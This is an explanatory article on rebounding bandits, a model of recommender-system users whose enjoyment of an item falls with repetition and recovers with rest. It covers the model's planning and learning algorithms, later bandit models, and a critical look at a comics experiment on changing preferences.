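# Rebounding bandits: Liu Leqi's work on users whose preferences change

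## What are rebounding bandits, and what problem do they address?

Rebounding bandits are a mathematical model of a recommender system whose user tires of an item when the system keeps offering it, and enjoys it again after a break. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In the model, a person's taste for a song or a restaurant changes with every recommendation, whereas most recommendation algorithms treat it as a fixed quantity that they can estimate more precisely with more data.

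Liu Leqi, who also publishes as Leqi Liu, worked on the paper as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University under Zachary Lipton, a co-author. She finished her PhD in 2023. In 2024, after a postdoctoral year at Princeton, she became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where she now works mainly on large language models. The paper forms the fourth chapter of her dissertation, *Human-Centered Machine Learning*. Neighbouring chapters contain an experiment on whether people's enjoyment of comics stays fixed and a model of users who abandon a recommender.

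### The bandit problem

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", so each option is called an "arm" and choosing it is called "pulling" the arm. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Delay-Dependent Payoffs*, give the example of a music service that wants to find out which genre a user likes best. The genres are the arms, and the reward is whether the user liked the song. When the service plays a jazz track, it learns something about the user's taste for jazz but not whether the user would have liked a pop track. A policy is a rule for choosing the next arm based on what has happened so far.

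The service has to balance two uses of a pull. It can exploit what it already knows by playing the genre with the best record, or explore by playing a genre it knows little about, which may waste a song. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, trace the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson on drug trials, where the same trade-off has higher stakes.

Researchers usually score a policy by its regret, which is the expected reward it loses compared with a benchmark policy, typically the best one available to someone who knew everything about the arms in advance. Suppose a listener likes 60 per cent of jazz tracks, 50 per cent of pop and 30 per cent of rock. If a service makes 100 recommendations, including 20 pop tracks and 10 rock tracks while it learns these preferences, its regret is 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 5 expected likes.

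That calculation depends on the standard assumption that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Under this assumption, the best policy is to play jazz forever. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi give a small example of how badly such a policy can do when users tire of repetition. One genre gives a reward of 1 after a break, but only 1/2 if it also filled the previous slot. A second genre gives slightly less than 1/2 after a break, and half that when repeated. Playing only the first genre averages 1/2 per song in the long run. Alternating averages nearly 3/4, even though each play of the second genre gives slightly less than replaying the first would have.

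### Satiation and the search for variety

Satiation is the fall in enjoyment of an item after repeated exposure, and it fades when the exposure stops. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence for it. In an experiment reported in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999), participants heard a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, and their enjoyment had clearly dropped by about the sixth play.

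In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) tested how much a pause between songs helps people keep enjoying them. They had 106 people listen to nine songs, either the same favourite each time or a shuffled mix of their top three, and either back to back or with a minute between plays. Enjoyment of the repeated favourite fell steeply when it played back to back, but with a one-minute gap the decline was too small to distinguish from zero. Listeners preferred the mix when songs played back to back, and the single favourite when plays were spaced. Only 20 people heard one song repeated back to back, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

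Marketing researchers came to satiation through a different question, why shoppers switch brands when the brands haven't changed. Experiments on brand loyalty in the 1960s held price, design and promotion constant, and people still alternated among their favourites. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, proposed that each soft drink adds to a mental or bodily "inventory" of attributes such as sweetness and carbonation. The inventory drains over time, and a person with plenty of sweetness in stock wants something else. To test the idea, McAlister collected 81 days of soft-drink diaries and preference rankings from 36 business students, fitted the model to the first 50 days and predicted the choices of the last 30. The model predicted them better than two versions of a model in which earlier choices don't affect later ones, even though McAlister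 had arbitrarily assumed that half the inventory survives from one day to the next for every student and every attribute.

However, switching is weaker evidence of satiation than falling enjoyment. Ratner and colleagues found that people also switch to items they enjoy less than they would have enjoyed repeating their favourite, apparently because a varied sequence seems better in retrospect. A user's switch to a new item in a recommender system therefore doesn't establish that they had tired of the old one.

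### The model

For each arm, Liu and colleagues keep track of a satiation level, s, a hidden number for how tired the user currently is of that item. It changes from one step to the next according to

s(t) = γ × (s(t−1) + u(t−1)) + z(t−1)

and a pull at step t gives the reward

reward(t) = b − λ × s(t).

The term u(t−1) is 1 if the system recommended the item at the previous step and 0 if it recommended something else. Each exposure adds one unit to the user's satiation, and the retention factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of the total that carries over to the next step. Liu and colleagues observe that we can happily eat tacos two days in a row but need time to recover from a steakhouse meal, so the steakhouse has the higher γ. The base reward b is what the user gets from the item when not satiated. The exposure influence factor λ, which is zero or positive, sets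 how much satiation reduces enjoyment, so a user with a low λ for the evening news hardly minds the repetition.

Finally, z is random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, that represents incidental influences the system does not observe. Because the noise enters the satiation level and not just the reward, its effect persists and fades over time, like the effect of an exposure. Satiation starts at zero and stays there until the first pull, since a user can't tire of a song they haven't heard. Every arm has its own b, γ and λ.

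If we ignore the noise and repeatedly substitute the first equation into itself, we find that a pull d steps ago lowers today's reward by λγ^d. Each pull's effect shrinks at a constant rate over time, and the total loss is the sum of these effects over all past pulls.

In this example, a song has b = 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 3, one of the settings that Liu and colleagues plot. The system plays it four times in a row and then stops. The last column gives the reward from playing the song at that step, whether or not the system plays it.

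| Step | Song played? | Satiation level | Reward from a play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | yes | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 5 | no | 0.938 | 0.19 |
| 6 | no | 0.469 | 1.59 |
| 7 | no | 0.234 | 2.30 |
| 8 | no | 0.117 | 2.65 |

The first repeat lowers the listener's enjoyment by 1.5 units, the second by a further 0.75 and the third by a further 0.375. Playing the song endlessly would push its satiation level towards γ/(1 − γ) = 1 and its reward towards zero. Recovery also slows down over time. If the listener skips the song at step 5 and hears it at step 6, it gives about 1.59, which is 1.41 more than it would have given at step 5. A second step of rest adds about 0.70 and a third about 0.35. Most of the benefit of a break comes early, and the reward approaches 3 without reaching it.

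With γ = 0.8 and λ = 1.5, the other setting in the paper's plots, the first repeat lowers the reward less, to 1.8, but satiation builds up with further plays. The fourth play in a row gives only 0.07, and one step of rest afterwards raises the reward to just 0.17, compared with 1.59 for the first song. Endless repetition would drive the reward towards −3. Negative rewards cause no mathematical problem, because only the differences between arms matter. If one of the arms stands for recommending nothing, at a reward of zero, a negative reward means that the user would prefer silence.

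The satiation equation has a precedent in economics. The standard economic model of choice over time assumes that people value each period's consumption independently of what they consumed before. *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) adds the effect of past consumption to that model. Their second paper, *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (2007), gives the rule as y(t+1) = γ(y(t) + x(t)), where y is the satiation level and x is the amount consumed. If x is either 0 or 1, this is the bandit equation without its noise. In Baucells and Sarin's model, the pleasure of a meal is the utility it adds beyond that of past consumption, on a curve that can flatten out. Liu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty that is linear in satiation, which keeps the whole system linear and lets them use estimation methods from control theory.

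### What the model assumes about people

The base reward b never changes, so a long enough rest restores a listener's original pleasure in a song, however often the system has played it. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, a review of research on satiation, reports evidence for and against such recovery. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, so a week was long enough to recover. People who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had barely recovered three weeks later. A γ close to 1 could produce similarly slow recovery, but time in the model advances one recommendation at a time. A night between two songs therefore has the same effect as a second, unless the designer adds an arm for recommending nothing.

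In the model, the arms also do not affect one another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a diner who has had too much pizza at Di Fara's will probably avoid Grimaldi's as well. Decades earlier, McAlister had raised the same objection to a model with a separate inventory for each brand, in which drinking four colas of other brands would not reduce the appetite for a Coke. Redden's review supports the objection, since eating one food also reduces the liking for others that share its flavour, texture or shape. A designer can reduce the problem by making each arm a whole genre or cuisine, but the model then ignores differences within it.

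In the model, exposure also never raises enjoyment, apart from the noise, because λ must be zero or positive. This excludes acquired tastes. Redden describes a study in which people ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week, expecting to like it less over time, and ended up liking it more. Baucells and Sarin consider both satiation and habit formation, which makes people want more of what they have already had. Liu and colleagues mention brand loyalty, where rewards grow with exposure, as a case for future work. Leaving out acquired tastes is probably the most serious of the omissions for a recommender, which is partly meant to introduce people to things they do not yet like.

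Redden also disputes the idea of an inventory that fills and drains, which the bandit model shares with McAlister's. In one experiment, participants looked at the same beach photograph for five minutes and then marked how often they had seen it, on a scale that made their exposure seem either high or low compared with other people's. Those who were led to think their exposure was high enjoyed the photograph less when they saw it again. On this view, satiation depends partly on what people remember and notice, and a count of past recommendations will miss some of it. The count may still be a usable approximation, since how often someone has heard a song surely affects whether they feel they have heard it too often.

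### Earlier bandits with changing rewards

Before Liu and colleagues, other researchers had let an arm's reward depend on its past. In the rotting bandits of Levine and colleagues, an arm's expected reward falls or stays level each time it is pulled. Their motivating examples were advertisements that lose their effect with each viewing and crowd workers who get bored with a task. Because an arm's expected reward never recovers, waiting brings no benefit, and the greedy policy, which always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward now, is optimal if the learner knows the rewards.

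Other models make the reward depend on the time since the last pull. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi assume that an arm's reward stays below its baseline for a certain number of steps after a pull, then returns to the full baseline. In *Blocking Bandits* (2019), the arm is unavailable during that period, as when a shop doesn't recommend the same product twice in a week. Kleinberg and Immorlica had earlier studied rewards that grow with the waiting time along a curve that flattens out. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021), from the same month as the rebounding bandits paper, doesn't assume any particular curve, so it can also model seasonal tastes.

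A model based only on waiting time cannot represent a listener growing more tired of a song with each repeat. When a song plays four times in a row, the second and fourth plays both come one step after the previous play, so the model assigns them the same expected reward, although in the example above they give 1.5 and 0.375. The model also misses that recovery depends on the number of earlier plays: after one step of rest, the song gives 2.25 to a listener who has heard it once and 1.59 to a listener who has heard it four times. The satiation level combines the number of exposures and their spacing in one quantity. A recommender can get pull counts and waiting times from its own logs, but it has to infer the satiation level from noisy rewards, and it gets a new observation for an item only by recommending it again.

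## How can a recommender plan and learn when its user tires of things?

A recommender that knew every item's b, γ and λ would still have to plan the order of its recommendations, because recommending an item lowers its later rewards. Liu and colleagues first study this planning problem without noise, then consider a recommender that has to estimate the parameters from the user's responses.

### Planning with known parameters

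The greedy policy can miss the highest total reward even with only two arms and three steps. Suppose λ = 1 for both arms, arm 2 has γ = 0.5, and the base rewards are 2 for arm 1 and 2.75 for arm 2. The greedy policy plays arm 2 twice, earning 2.75 and then 2.25. At the third step either arm would give 2, so its total is 7. Playing arm 2, then arm 1, then arm 2 again gives 2.75 + 2 + 2.5 = 7.25. Resting arm 2 lowers the second reward by 0.25 but raises the third by 0.5. Planning two steps ahead would not help here, since the benefit of the rest arrives only at step three.

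However, the greedy policy is optimal for any number of steps when all arms have the same b, γ and λ. It then plays the arms in a fixed rotation, which doesn't require knowing the parameters. If all of a listener's songs are like the one in the first section's table, repeating one song forever gives a long-run reward of 0 per play, alternating two gives 2, and rotating through five gives about 2.90.

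Liu and colleagues prove this result by swapping recommendations. Suppose an optimal schedule sometimes plays an arm other than the one with the lowest satiation. The last time this happens, it plays arm A, with satiation s(A), and then arm B, which had the lower satiation s(B). Satiation reduces the total reward over the two steps by λ × (s(A) + γs(B)). In the reverse order, it reduces the reward by λ × (s(B) + γs(A)), which is less by λ(1 − γ)(s(A) − s(B)).

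The swap also affects later steps, because it leaves the user a little more tired of A and a little less tired of B. This does no harm if, at every later point, B has been played at least as often as A since the swap. If A has been played more often, the proof exchanges A and B in the rest of the schedule, which is possible because the arms are identical. If the arm with more plays changes along the way, the proof switches method each time. The new schedule always earns more than the supposedly optimal one, which is a contradiction. When the arms differ, exchanging them changes the rewards and the argument fails.

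For arms that differ, finding the best schedule is a large search problem. Five arms and 30 steps allow 5^30 schedules, or about 10^21. Liu and colleagues therefore propose the w-lookahead policy, which plans the best next w pulls given the user's current satiation, carries them all out, and then plans again. A window of w = 1 is the greedy policy, and a window as long as the whole horizon T gives the optimal schedule. They prove that the reward lost by using a shorter window is at most

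λγ(1 − γ^(T−w)) / (1 − γ)² × (T/w, rounded up),

where λ and γ are the largest values among the arms.

The proof replaces the optimal schedule with the lookahead schedule one window at a time. Within a window, the lookahead policy earns at least as much as any other sequence starting from the same state. It can lose reward only in later windows, by leaving the user more satiated. The difference in satiation is at most γ/(1 − γ) and shrinks by a factor of γ at every step, so the loss from each window is bounded. With windows of about √T steps, the total loss grows no faster than √T.

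### How well lookahead does in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on five simulated arms. The first four columns of the table below give the arms' settings. The last two give each arm's long-run reward, first if the recommender plays that arm at every step and then if it rotates through all five. These rewards come from the model's equations with the noise left out.

| Arm | b | γ | λ | Reward when played continuously | Reward in a rotation of five |
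|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.0 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | −0.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | −2.7 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.0 | 9.03 |

A commercial solver took 1,610 seconds to find the optimal schedule for 30 steps. It computed the lookahead policies with windows from 1 to 15 in under 2 seconds each, and they earned a similar total. For 100 steps, the solver had not finished after 24 hours. Its best schedule earned 491.3, and it had proved that no schedule could earn more than 555.3, which is 13 per cent more. The lookahead policies took at most 40 seconds and earned about as much as the solver's best schedule, so they may fall short of the optimum by several per cent.

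The solver's schedule was not optimal. According to the model's equations, repeating the sequence 5, 3, 5, 2 for 100 steps earns about 491.7. This sequence plays arm 5, by far the most enjoyable, every other step and fills the gaps with arms 3 and 2 while arm 5 recovers.

The theoretical bound is too loose to be useful in this example. For 100 steps and a window of 10, it allows a loss of about 600, which is more than the total reward any schedule can earn, so even a policy that earned nothing would satisfy it. The bound is loose partly because it combines the largest λ, 3, with the largest γ, 0.8, although no arm has both. The evidence that lookahead works well for these arms therefore comes from the simulation.

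### Learning the parameters

In practice, b, γ and λ are unknown, and because the model includes random noise, a user's satiation can't be determined from the history of recommendations alone. Liu and colleagues propose a three-stage algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan (EEP).

1. **Explore.** The algorithm pulls each arm repeatedly, about T^(2/3)/K times in a row, where K is the number of arms. The user has no satiation at the first pull, so the first reward equals b. Subtracting each later reward from b gives λs, the loss from satiation at that moment.
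2. **Estimate.** When the pulls are consecutive, each loss depends on the one before: next loss = γ × current loss + λγ + noise. This is the equation of a straight line with slope γ and intercept λγ. The algorithm fits the line by least squares and divides the intercept by the slope to get λ.
3. **Plan.** The algorithm runs the w-lookahead policy for the remaining steps, using the estimates as if they were the true values.

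The song in the first section's table shows how the estimate works. Its rewards were 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so its losses are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. When the loss rises from 0 to 1.5, the next loss rises from 1.5 to 2.25, so the slope is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5, which is γ. The intercept is 1.5, and dividing it by γ gives λ = 3. With noise, the points scatter around the line, so the algorithm needs more of them.

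Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and once an arm has been pulled enough times, the errors in γ and λ shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pulls, so four times as many pulls halve the errors. The proof is harder than for an ordinary regression because the observations aren't independent, since each loss is the outcome at one point and the predictor at the next. In simulations, the errors fell at the predicted rate.

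The regret of EEP then grows no faster than √K × T^(2/3) × log T, provided that T is large enough and the window is no longer than T^(2/3). Exploration takes about T^(2/3) steps, each with a bounded loss, and yields about T^(2/3)/K observations per arm. The resulting estimation errors are around √K × T^(−1/3), which add up to √K × T^(2/3) over T steps. Ignoring the logarithm, a horizon eight times as long makes the regret about four times as large, so the average loss per step halves. In simulations with 60 to 400 steps, the regret grew at close to this rate.

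Standard bandit algorithms do better, with regret that grows like √T, because they keep learning while they exploit what they know. This is difficult in a rebounding bandit. If the user last heard a song m steps ago, the slope of the line is γ^m and the intercept is λγ^m. A recommender trying to please the user will play songs at irregular intervals, so its observations fall on many different lines. Liu and colleagues note that maximum likelihood could still estimate the parameters, but that it is hard to prove how much data this would need. EEP avoids the problem by separating learning from planning. Once it starts planning, it ignores the rewards, so it never corrects a bad estimate.

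### What the regret bound guarantees

The bound applies to w-step lookahead regret, which Liu and colleagues take from Pike-Burke and Grünewälder. This measure divides the horizon into periods of w steps and, in each period, compares the learner's expected reward with that of the best fixed sequence of w pulls. That sequence is chosen using the true parameters, but it starts with the user as the learner has left them. If the learner has worn the user out, the benchmark also starts with a worn-out user, so the damage done in earlier periods doesn't count as regret in later ones.

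When w = 1, a greedy policy that knows the parameters has zero w-step regret in every rebounding bandit, including the example where it earned 7 instead of 7.25. A policy can therefore have low w-step regret and still earn a poor total, especially when the window is short compared with the time users take to recover. The paper's appendix comes closer to a guarantee for the whole horizon. It shows that a plan based on estimated parameters, with a window of √T, falls short of the best fixed schedule by an amount that grows no faster than √T. But this result requires earlier data in proportion to T, and the comparison leaves out the reward lost in collecting that data.

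Exploration would be unpleasant for a real user. With 1,000 steps and five arms, EEP plays each one about 20 times in a row. The rewards for the simulated arms would fall towards the values in the table's fifth column, which average about zero, and some listeners would presumably close the app.

The appendix describes a gentler way to explore, which is to play the arms in rotation. This also keeps the interval between plays of each arm constant, and the regret bound has the same order. In the simulated example, a rotation would give a reward of about 3.85 per step instead of zero. But the recommender learns less about satiation from each play, because the user has mostly recovered by the next play of the same arm. With γ = 0.5 and a rotation of five arms, the slope is only 0.5^5 ≈ 0.03, and converting it back into γ can magnify an error by a factor of up to 16, a constant that the 1/√n rate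 does not show.

The estimation method also assumes that the learner observes rewards without measurement error, but human ratings contain such errors. Random errors don't undermine the planning results, which concern expected values, but they can distort the estimates. An error in the first rating would give the wrong b and shift every later loss by the same amount. Errors in later ratings would affect both the predictor and the outcome in the regression, which biases the estimate of γ towards zero however much data the recommender collects. The simulations could not reveal this problem because Liu and colleagues generated all the data from their own model.

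### Later bandit models

Several later papers use a harder test, measuring regret against the best sequence for the whole horizon. In *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, rewards may be noisy, and an arm's expected reward depends on how long the current run of plays, or the current break, has lasted. The greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly in this model. If an arm gives almost nothing without a break and the only other arm gives 0, the policy will keep playing the first arm instead of giving it a break.

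The paper proves that finding the optimal schedule is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every large case. Its learning algorithm instead chooses short blocks of recommendations, and its regret grows like K × T^(3/4). This rate is faster than EEP's, but it is measured against a benchmark policy that starts with a fresh user. The model is unrealistic in that one different song erases the memory of how long the previous run was. *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) gives the first efficient planning method for this model that guarantees a constant fraction of the optimal reward. The method requires rewards that only rise with rest and only fall with repetition, and the paper leaves learning as an open problem.

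Other researchers have dropped the assumption that arms don't affect one another. In *Linear Bandits with Memory*, Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023) describe each song by a list of features, so playing rock reduces the appetite for rock a lot and for pop a little. An exponent determines whether exposure lowers or raises enjoyment, so the model can represent acquired tastes, though a single exponent applies to all songs. A song's effect has full weight for a fixed number of steps and then disappears, whereas satiation in a rebounding bandit fades gradually.

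Clerici and colleagues proved that their algorithm's regret against the best sequence grows no faster than T^(3/4). Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, tightened this bound to about √T for the same algorithm. The earlier proof had treated the recommendations in a block as if the learner chose them one after another, although it chooses the whole block at once. The 2026 paper also extends the model to clicks and bounded ratings, which are closer to what recommenders observe. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, instead model a hidden user state that changes without randomness as the user interacts with different types of content. Their learning algorithms cover users who change at any speed, from not at all to quickly.

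*Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest successor to the rebounding bandit. Its hidden state still follows linear equations, but the parts of the state can influence one another, and the rewards are noisy as well as the state. The algorithm explores with random actions and estimates directly how an action taken a given number of steps ago affects the current action's reward. This removes two of EEP's weaknesses. The actions don't need regular spacing, and noisy ratings don't bias the estimates, because the predictors in the regression are the actions themselves, which the recommender knows exactly. The regret again grows like T^(2/3), but it is measured against the best fixed sequence of actions for the whole horizon. The theorem assumes that the learner can find the best plan for its estimates, which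 is an NP-hard problem. In simulations of at most 17 steps, short enough to check by brute force, an approximate method came very close to the optimum.

*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the regret in this model to about √T by combining exploration with exploitation. Because the effect of old actions fades, the learner can ignore all but the most recent ones and treat a block of actions as a single choice. It picks the block with the highest plausible reward given the data, carries it out, updates its estimates and chooses again.

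Hwang and colleagues group rebounding bandits with models that treat each arm separately and are less suited to large catalogues of related items. Their result appears to apply to rebounding bandits too, though they don't discuss this. If every action includes a component that never changes, that component can represent the base rewards, and the two models then agree from the second step on. A recommender could then learn a rebounding bandit with regret of about √T against the best sequence for the whole horizon, although the bound grows with the square of the number of arms, compared with √K for EEP. The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the best block exactly each time, and they leave an efficient way of doing so to future work. In tests on two simulated systems, their algorithm collected reward faster than the explore-then-commit method.

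## Do people's preferences really change with what they are shown?

The simulations in the previous section assumed that preferences change. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in people. The four researchers who wrote the rebounding bandits paper worked with Giulio Zhou on the study and presented it at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

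### The comics experiment

The team recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $7.50 each to read 50 comics in under half an hour. After each comic, participants rated their enjoyment from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, which served as the arms: liberal political cartoons, conservative political cartoons, a family strip, an office strip and a series of unconnected gags. The team chose comics because they are quick to read and because, unlike with music, few people have strong opinions about them beforehand. As an attention check, participants also answered a simple question about each comic, such as how many characters it contained. The analysis kept the 316 of 360 people who passed.

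The main comparison is between two randomly assigned groups that read the same 50 comics, with the comics within each series in the same order. One group, of 40 people, rotated through the series, reading one comic from each at a time. The other group, of 38, read ten comics from one series before starting the next. If a reader's enjoyment of a series doesn't depend on what they have already read, each series should get the same average rating in both groups, apart from chance.

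The table gives each series' average rating in rotation minus its average in blocks, so a positive number means people enjoyed the series more in rotation. Heavy readers are those who said they read comics every day.

| Series | All readers | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.573 | 1.475 | −0.664 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.445 | 1.274 | −0.694 |
| Family | 0.290 | 0.784 | −0.394 |
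| Gag | 0.132 | 0.635 | −0.556 |
| Office | 0.047 | 0.552 | −0.647 |

Across all readers, Liu and colleagues found significant differences for the two political series and the family strip, but not for the gag and office comics. They concluded that preferences are not fixed, even over half an hour. For every series, the 45 light readers preferred rotation and the 33 heavy readers preferred blocks, and all ten differences were significant.

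The light readers' ratings fit a rebounding bandit, since rotation puts five steps between plays of the same series instead of one. The heavy readers' ratings don't fit, because in the model, spacing out a series never makes it less enjoyable on average.

Even where the averages differ in the direction the model predicts, they are little help in estimating its parameters. The 0.573 difference for the liberal cartoons could come from a γ of 0.5 and a λ of about 0.74, or from a γ of 0.8 and a λ of about 0.32. The team did not fit the rebounding bandit to the ratings.

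### How strong the evidence is

Liu and colleagues corrected for five tests and set the significance level at 0.1, which means they accepted a 10 per cent chance of at least one false positive. At the more usual level of 0.05, the result for the family strip would no longer be statistically significant.

A more serious problem is that the confidence intervals come from resampling individual ratings. This treats the 400 ratings of a series in the rotation group as if they came from 400 people, when 40 people gave ten each. Some people rate everything generously, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten from different people. The paper describes a significance test that shuffles people between the groups, keeping each person's ratings together. That would avoid the problem, but the reported p-values almost exactly match those implied by the intervals based on individual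 ratings.

The rotation group's ratings added up to 316.5 per person on average and the block group's to 301.6, a difference of 14.9 points, or 0.3 per comic. The paper gives 95 per cent intervals of 216 to 417 and 201 to 427 for these totals. These intervals are too wide to describe the uncertainty in an average of about 40 people, so they presumably describe the spread between individuals. If so, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 12 points and could easily be due to chance. A group that happened to contain more generous raters would score higher on all five series, as the rotation group did.

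The light readers' preference for rotation averages 0.94 points per comic. By the same calculation, that is about three standard errors from zero if light and heavy readers vary equally. The heavy readers' preference for blocks averages 0.59 points, about one and a half standard errors from zero, and may be chance. The light readers' result is therefore the experiment's best evidence that order matters. But the team split the readers to understand the main result, and each subgroup has only 16 to 23 people, so the difference between light and heavy readers needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

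### Satiation or general fatigue?

Few people read 50 comics in one sitting, and Liu and colleagues list uncontrolled boredom among the study's limitations. Boredom could distort the result for a single series, because readers reach the first block fresh and the last block tired, whereas in rotation every series is spread over the whole session. But if tiredness depended only on how many comics a person had read, it would raise some of the five series' differences and lower others by the same total amount, because both groups read 50 comics. Tiredness of that kind can't explain why light readers rated all five series higher in rotation.

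Successive comics from a series are five places apart in rotation but adjacent in blocks. General tiredness should therefore make ratings fall faster from one comic in a series to the next in rotation, shrinking rotation's advantage. Among light readers, the advantage instead grew for every series except the family strip, which is the pattern satiation would produce. This comparison uses fitted lines and is not a formal test.

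Some causes other than readers tiring of a series would produce the same result. Ten comics of one kind may make the whole task tedious, and some readers may like variety. An experiment could separate these explanations by bringing a series back after breaks of different lengths and measuring how far its ratings recover. The block group never returned to a series after reading its ten comics.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. All the differences are smaller than 1.5 points on a nine-point scale, the sample is small, and a random sequence would have been a useful third comparison. Comics in the same series also vary in quality, so it is debatable whether a series counts as one arm. That variation doesn't bias the comparison between the groups, because they read the same comics, but it would be a problem for EEP, which needs exact rewards to estimate satiation.

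### Ratings in the moment and judgements afterwards

The remaining participants either chose each series themselves or received comics from one of four standard bandit algorithms, all of which assume fixed preferences. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each series' average rating, larger for series it has tried less often, and picks the series with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a plausible rating for each series from a probability distribution based on the ratings so far and picks the series with the highest draw. Explore-then-commit tries the series for six comics and then shows the one with the best average. The ε-greedy algorithm shows the series with the best average 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

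Afterwards, participants said whether the sequence had captured their preferences well, which the team calls hindsight satisfaction. They also said whether they would rather choose comics themselves.

| Method | People | Average total rating | Satisfied afterwards | Would rather choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | 74 | 319.4 | 81% | 72% |
| UCB | 40 | 323.7 | 75% | 50% |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312.4 | 73% | 68% |
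| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324.5 | 77% | 59% |
| ε-greedy | 41 | 307.6 | 80% | 59% |
| Rotation | 40 | 316.5 | 78% | 63% |
| Blocks | 38 | 301.6 | 63% | 66% |

The two measures rank the methods differently. UCB earned a higher total than self-selection but satisfied a smaller share of people, and ε-greedy had the second-lowest total but the second-highest satisfaction. Liu and colleagues suggest that designers should consider more than total reward, but stress that this part of the study is exploratory.

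The gap between UCB and self-selection is weak evidence. In the UCB group, 30 of 40 people were satisfied, compared with 60 of 74 in the self-selection group, and three more satisfied UCB users would have reversed the gap. Only the block group was significantly less satisfied than the self-selection group. The question may also favour self-selection, since people are likely to agree that comics they picked themselves matched their preferences.

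A memory test gives some reason to expect the two measures to differ, because a judgement made afterwards can't be a simple sum of ratings that people only partly remember. Participants correctly recognised whether they had read a comic about 90 per cent of the time, but they were right about whether they had given it at least a 5 only about 70 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent in the block group.

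### Other ways in which exposure changes liking

Satiation is one of several effects psychologists have found. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for three others and turns each into a model of a recommender system's user.

The first is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, people saw pictures of invented products in different proportions, and each extra viewing raised the rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation emphasized how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. Curmei and colleagues represent items and preferences as lists of features, and each exposure moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards the item. Suppose that fraction is a tenth and a user whose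 preferences match an item exactly would rate it 1. A user who initially rates the item 0.2 will rate it 0.28 after one exposure and 0.35 after two.

This model predicts that blocks would do better than rotation in the comics experiment. Ten comics in a row from one series pull a reader's preferences steadily towards it, while in rotation the other four series keep pulling them away. Mere exposure could therefore explain the heavy readers' result, if that result is real, although one would expect familiarity to matter more to people who rarely read comics.

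Operant conditioning makes people repeat what has rewarded them. In the model, users' preferences move towards content that is better than they expected and away from content that disappoints them. Most of the evidence comes from animals. In the human experiment closest to recommendation, shoppers chose between two online shops, and a significant share followed incentives the researchers had set, such as delivery costs. Curmei and colleagues point out that these experiments measure behaviour, so concluding that preferences changed requires a further assumption.

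Hedonic adaptation is the return of enjoyment to a baseline after something raises or lowers it. People's happiness with a sticker they had put on an everyday object fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Satiation would also explain these declines, but adaptation can continue without further exposure.

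Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their models fit data from real recommenders.

### Recent measurements

Listening records suggest that familiarity can first raise a user's interest in a song and satiation can later lower it. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, analysed about 11 million plays and skips by 40,600 users of the music service Deezer. After the first listen, the chance that a user would play a song for at least 30 seconds instead of skipping it rose with repeated plays, peaked at around the tenth and then fell. A rebounding bandit can reproduce the later fall but not the initial rise.

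The same records show how hard it is to measure satiation without an experiment. Users tended not to skip a song they had only just heard, although that is when satiation should be highest. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that these users liked the song so much that they were playing it on a loop. Each point on the curve also averages over a different set of people, because users who lose interest in a song stop playing it.

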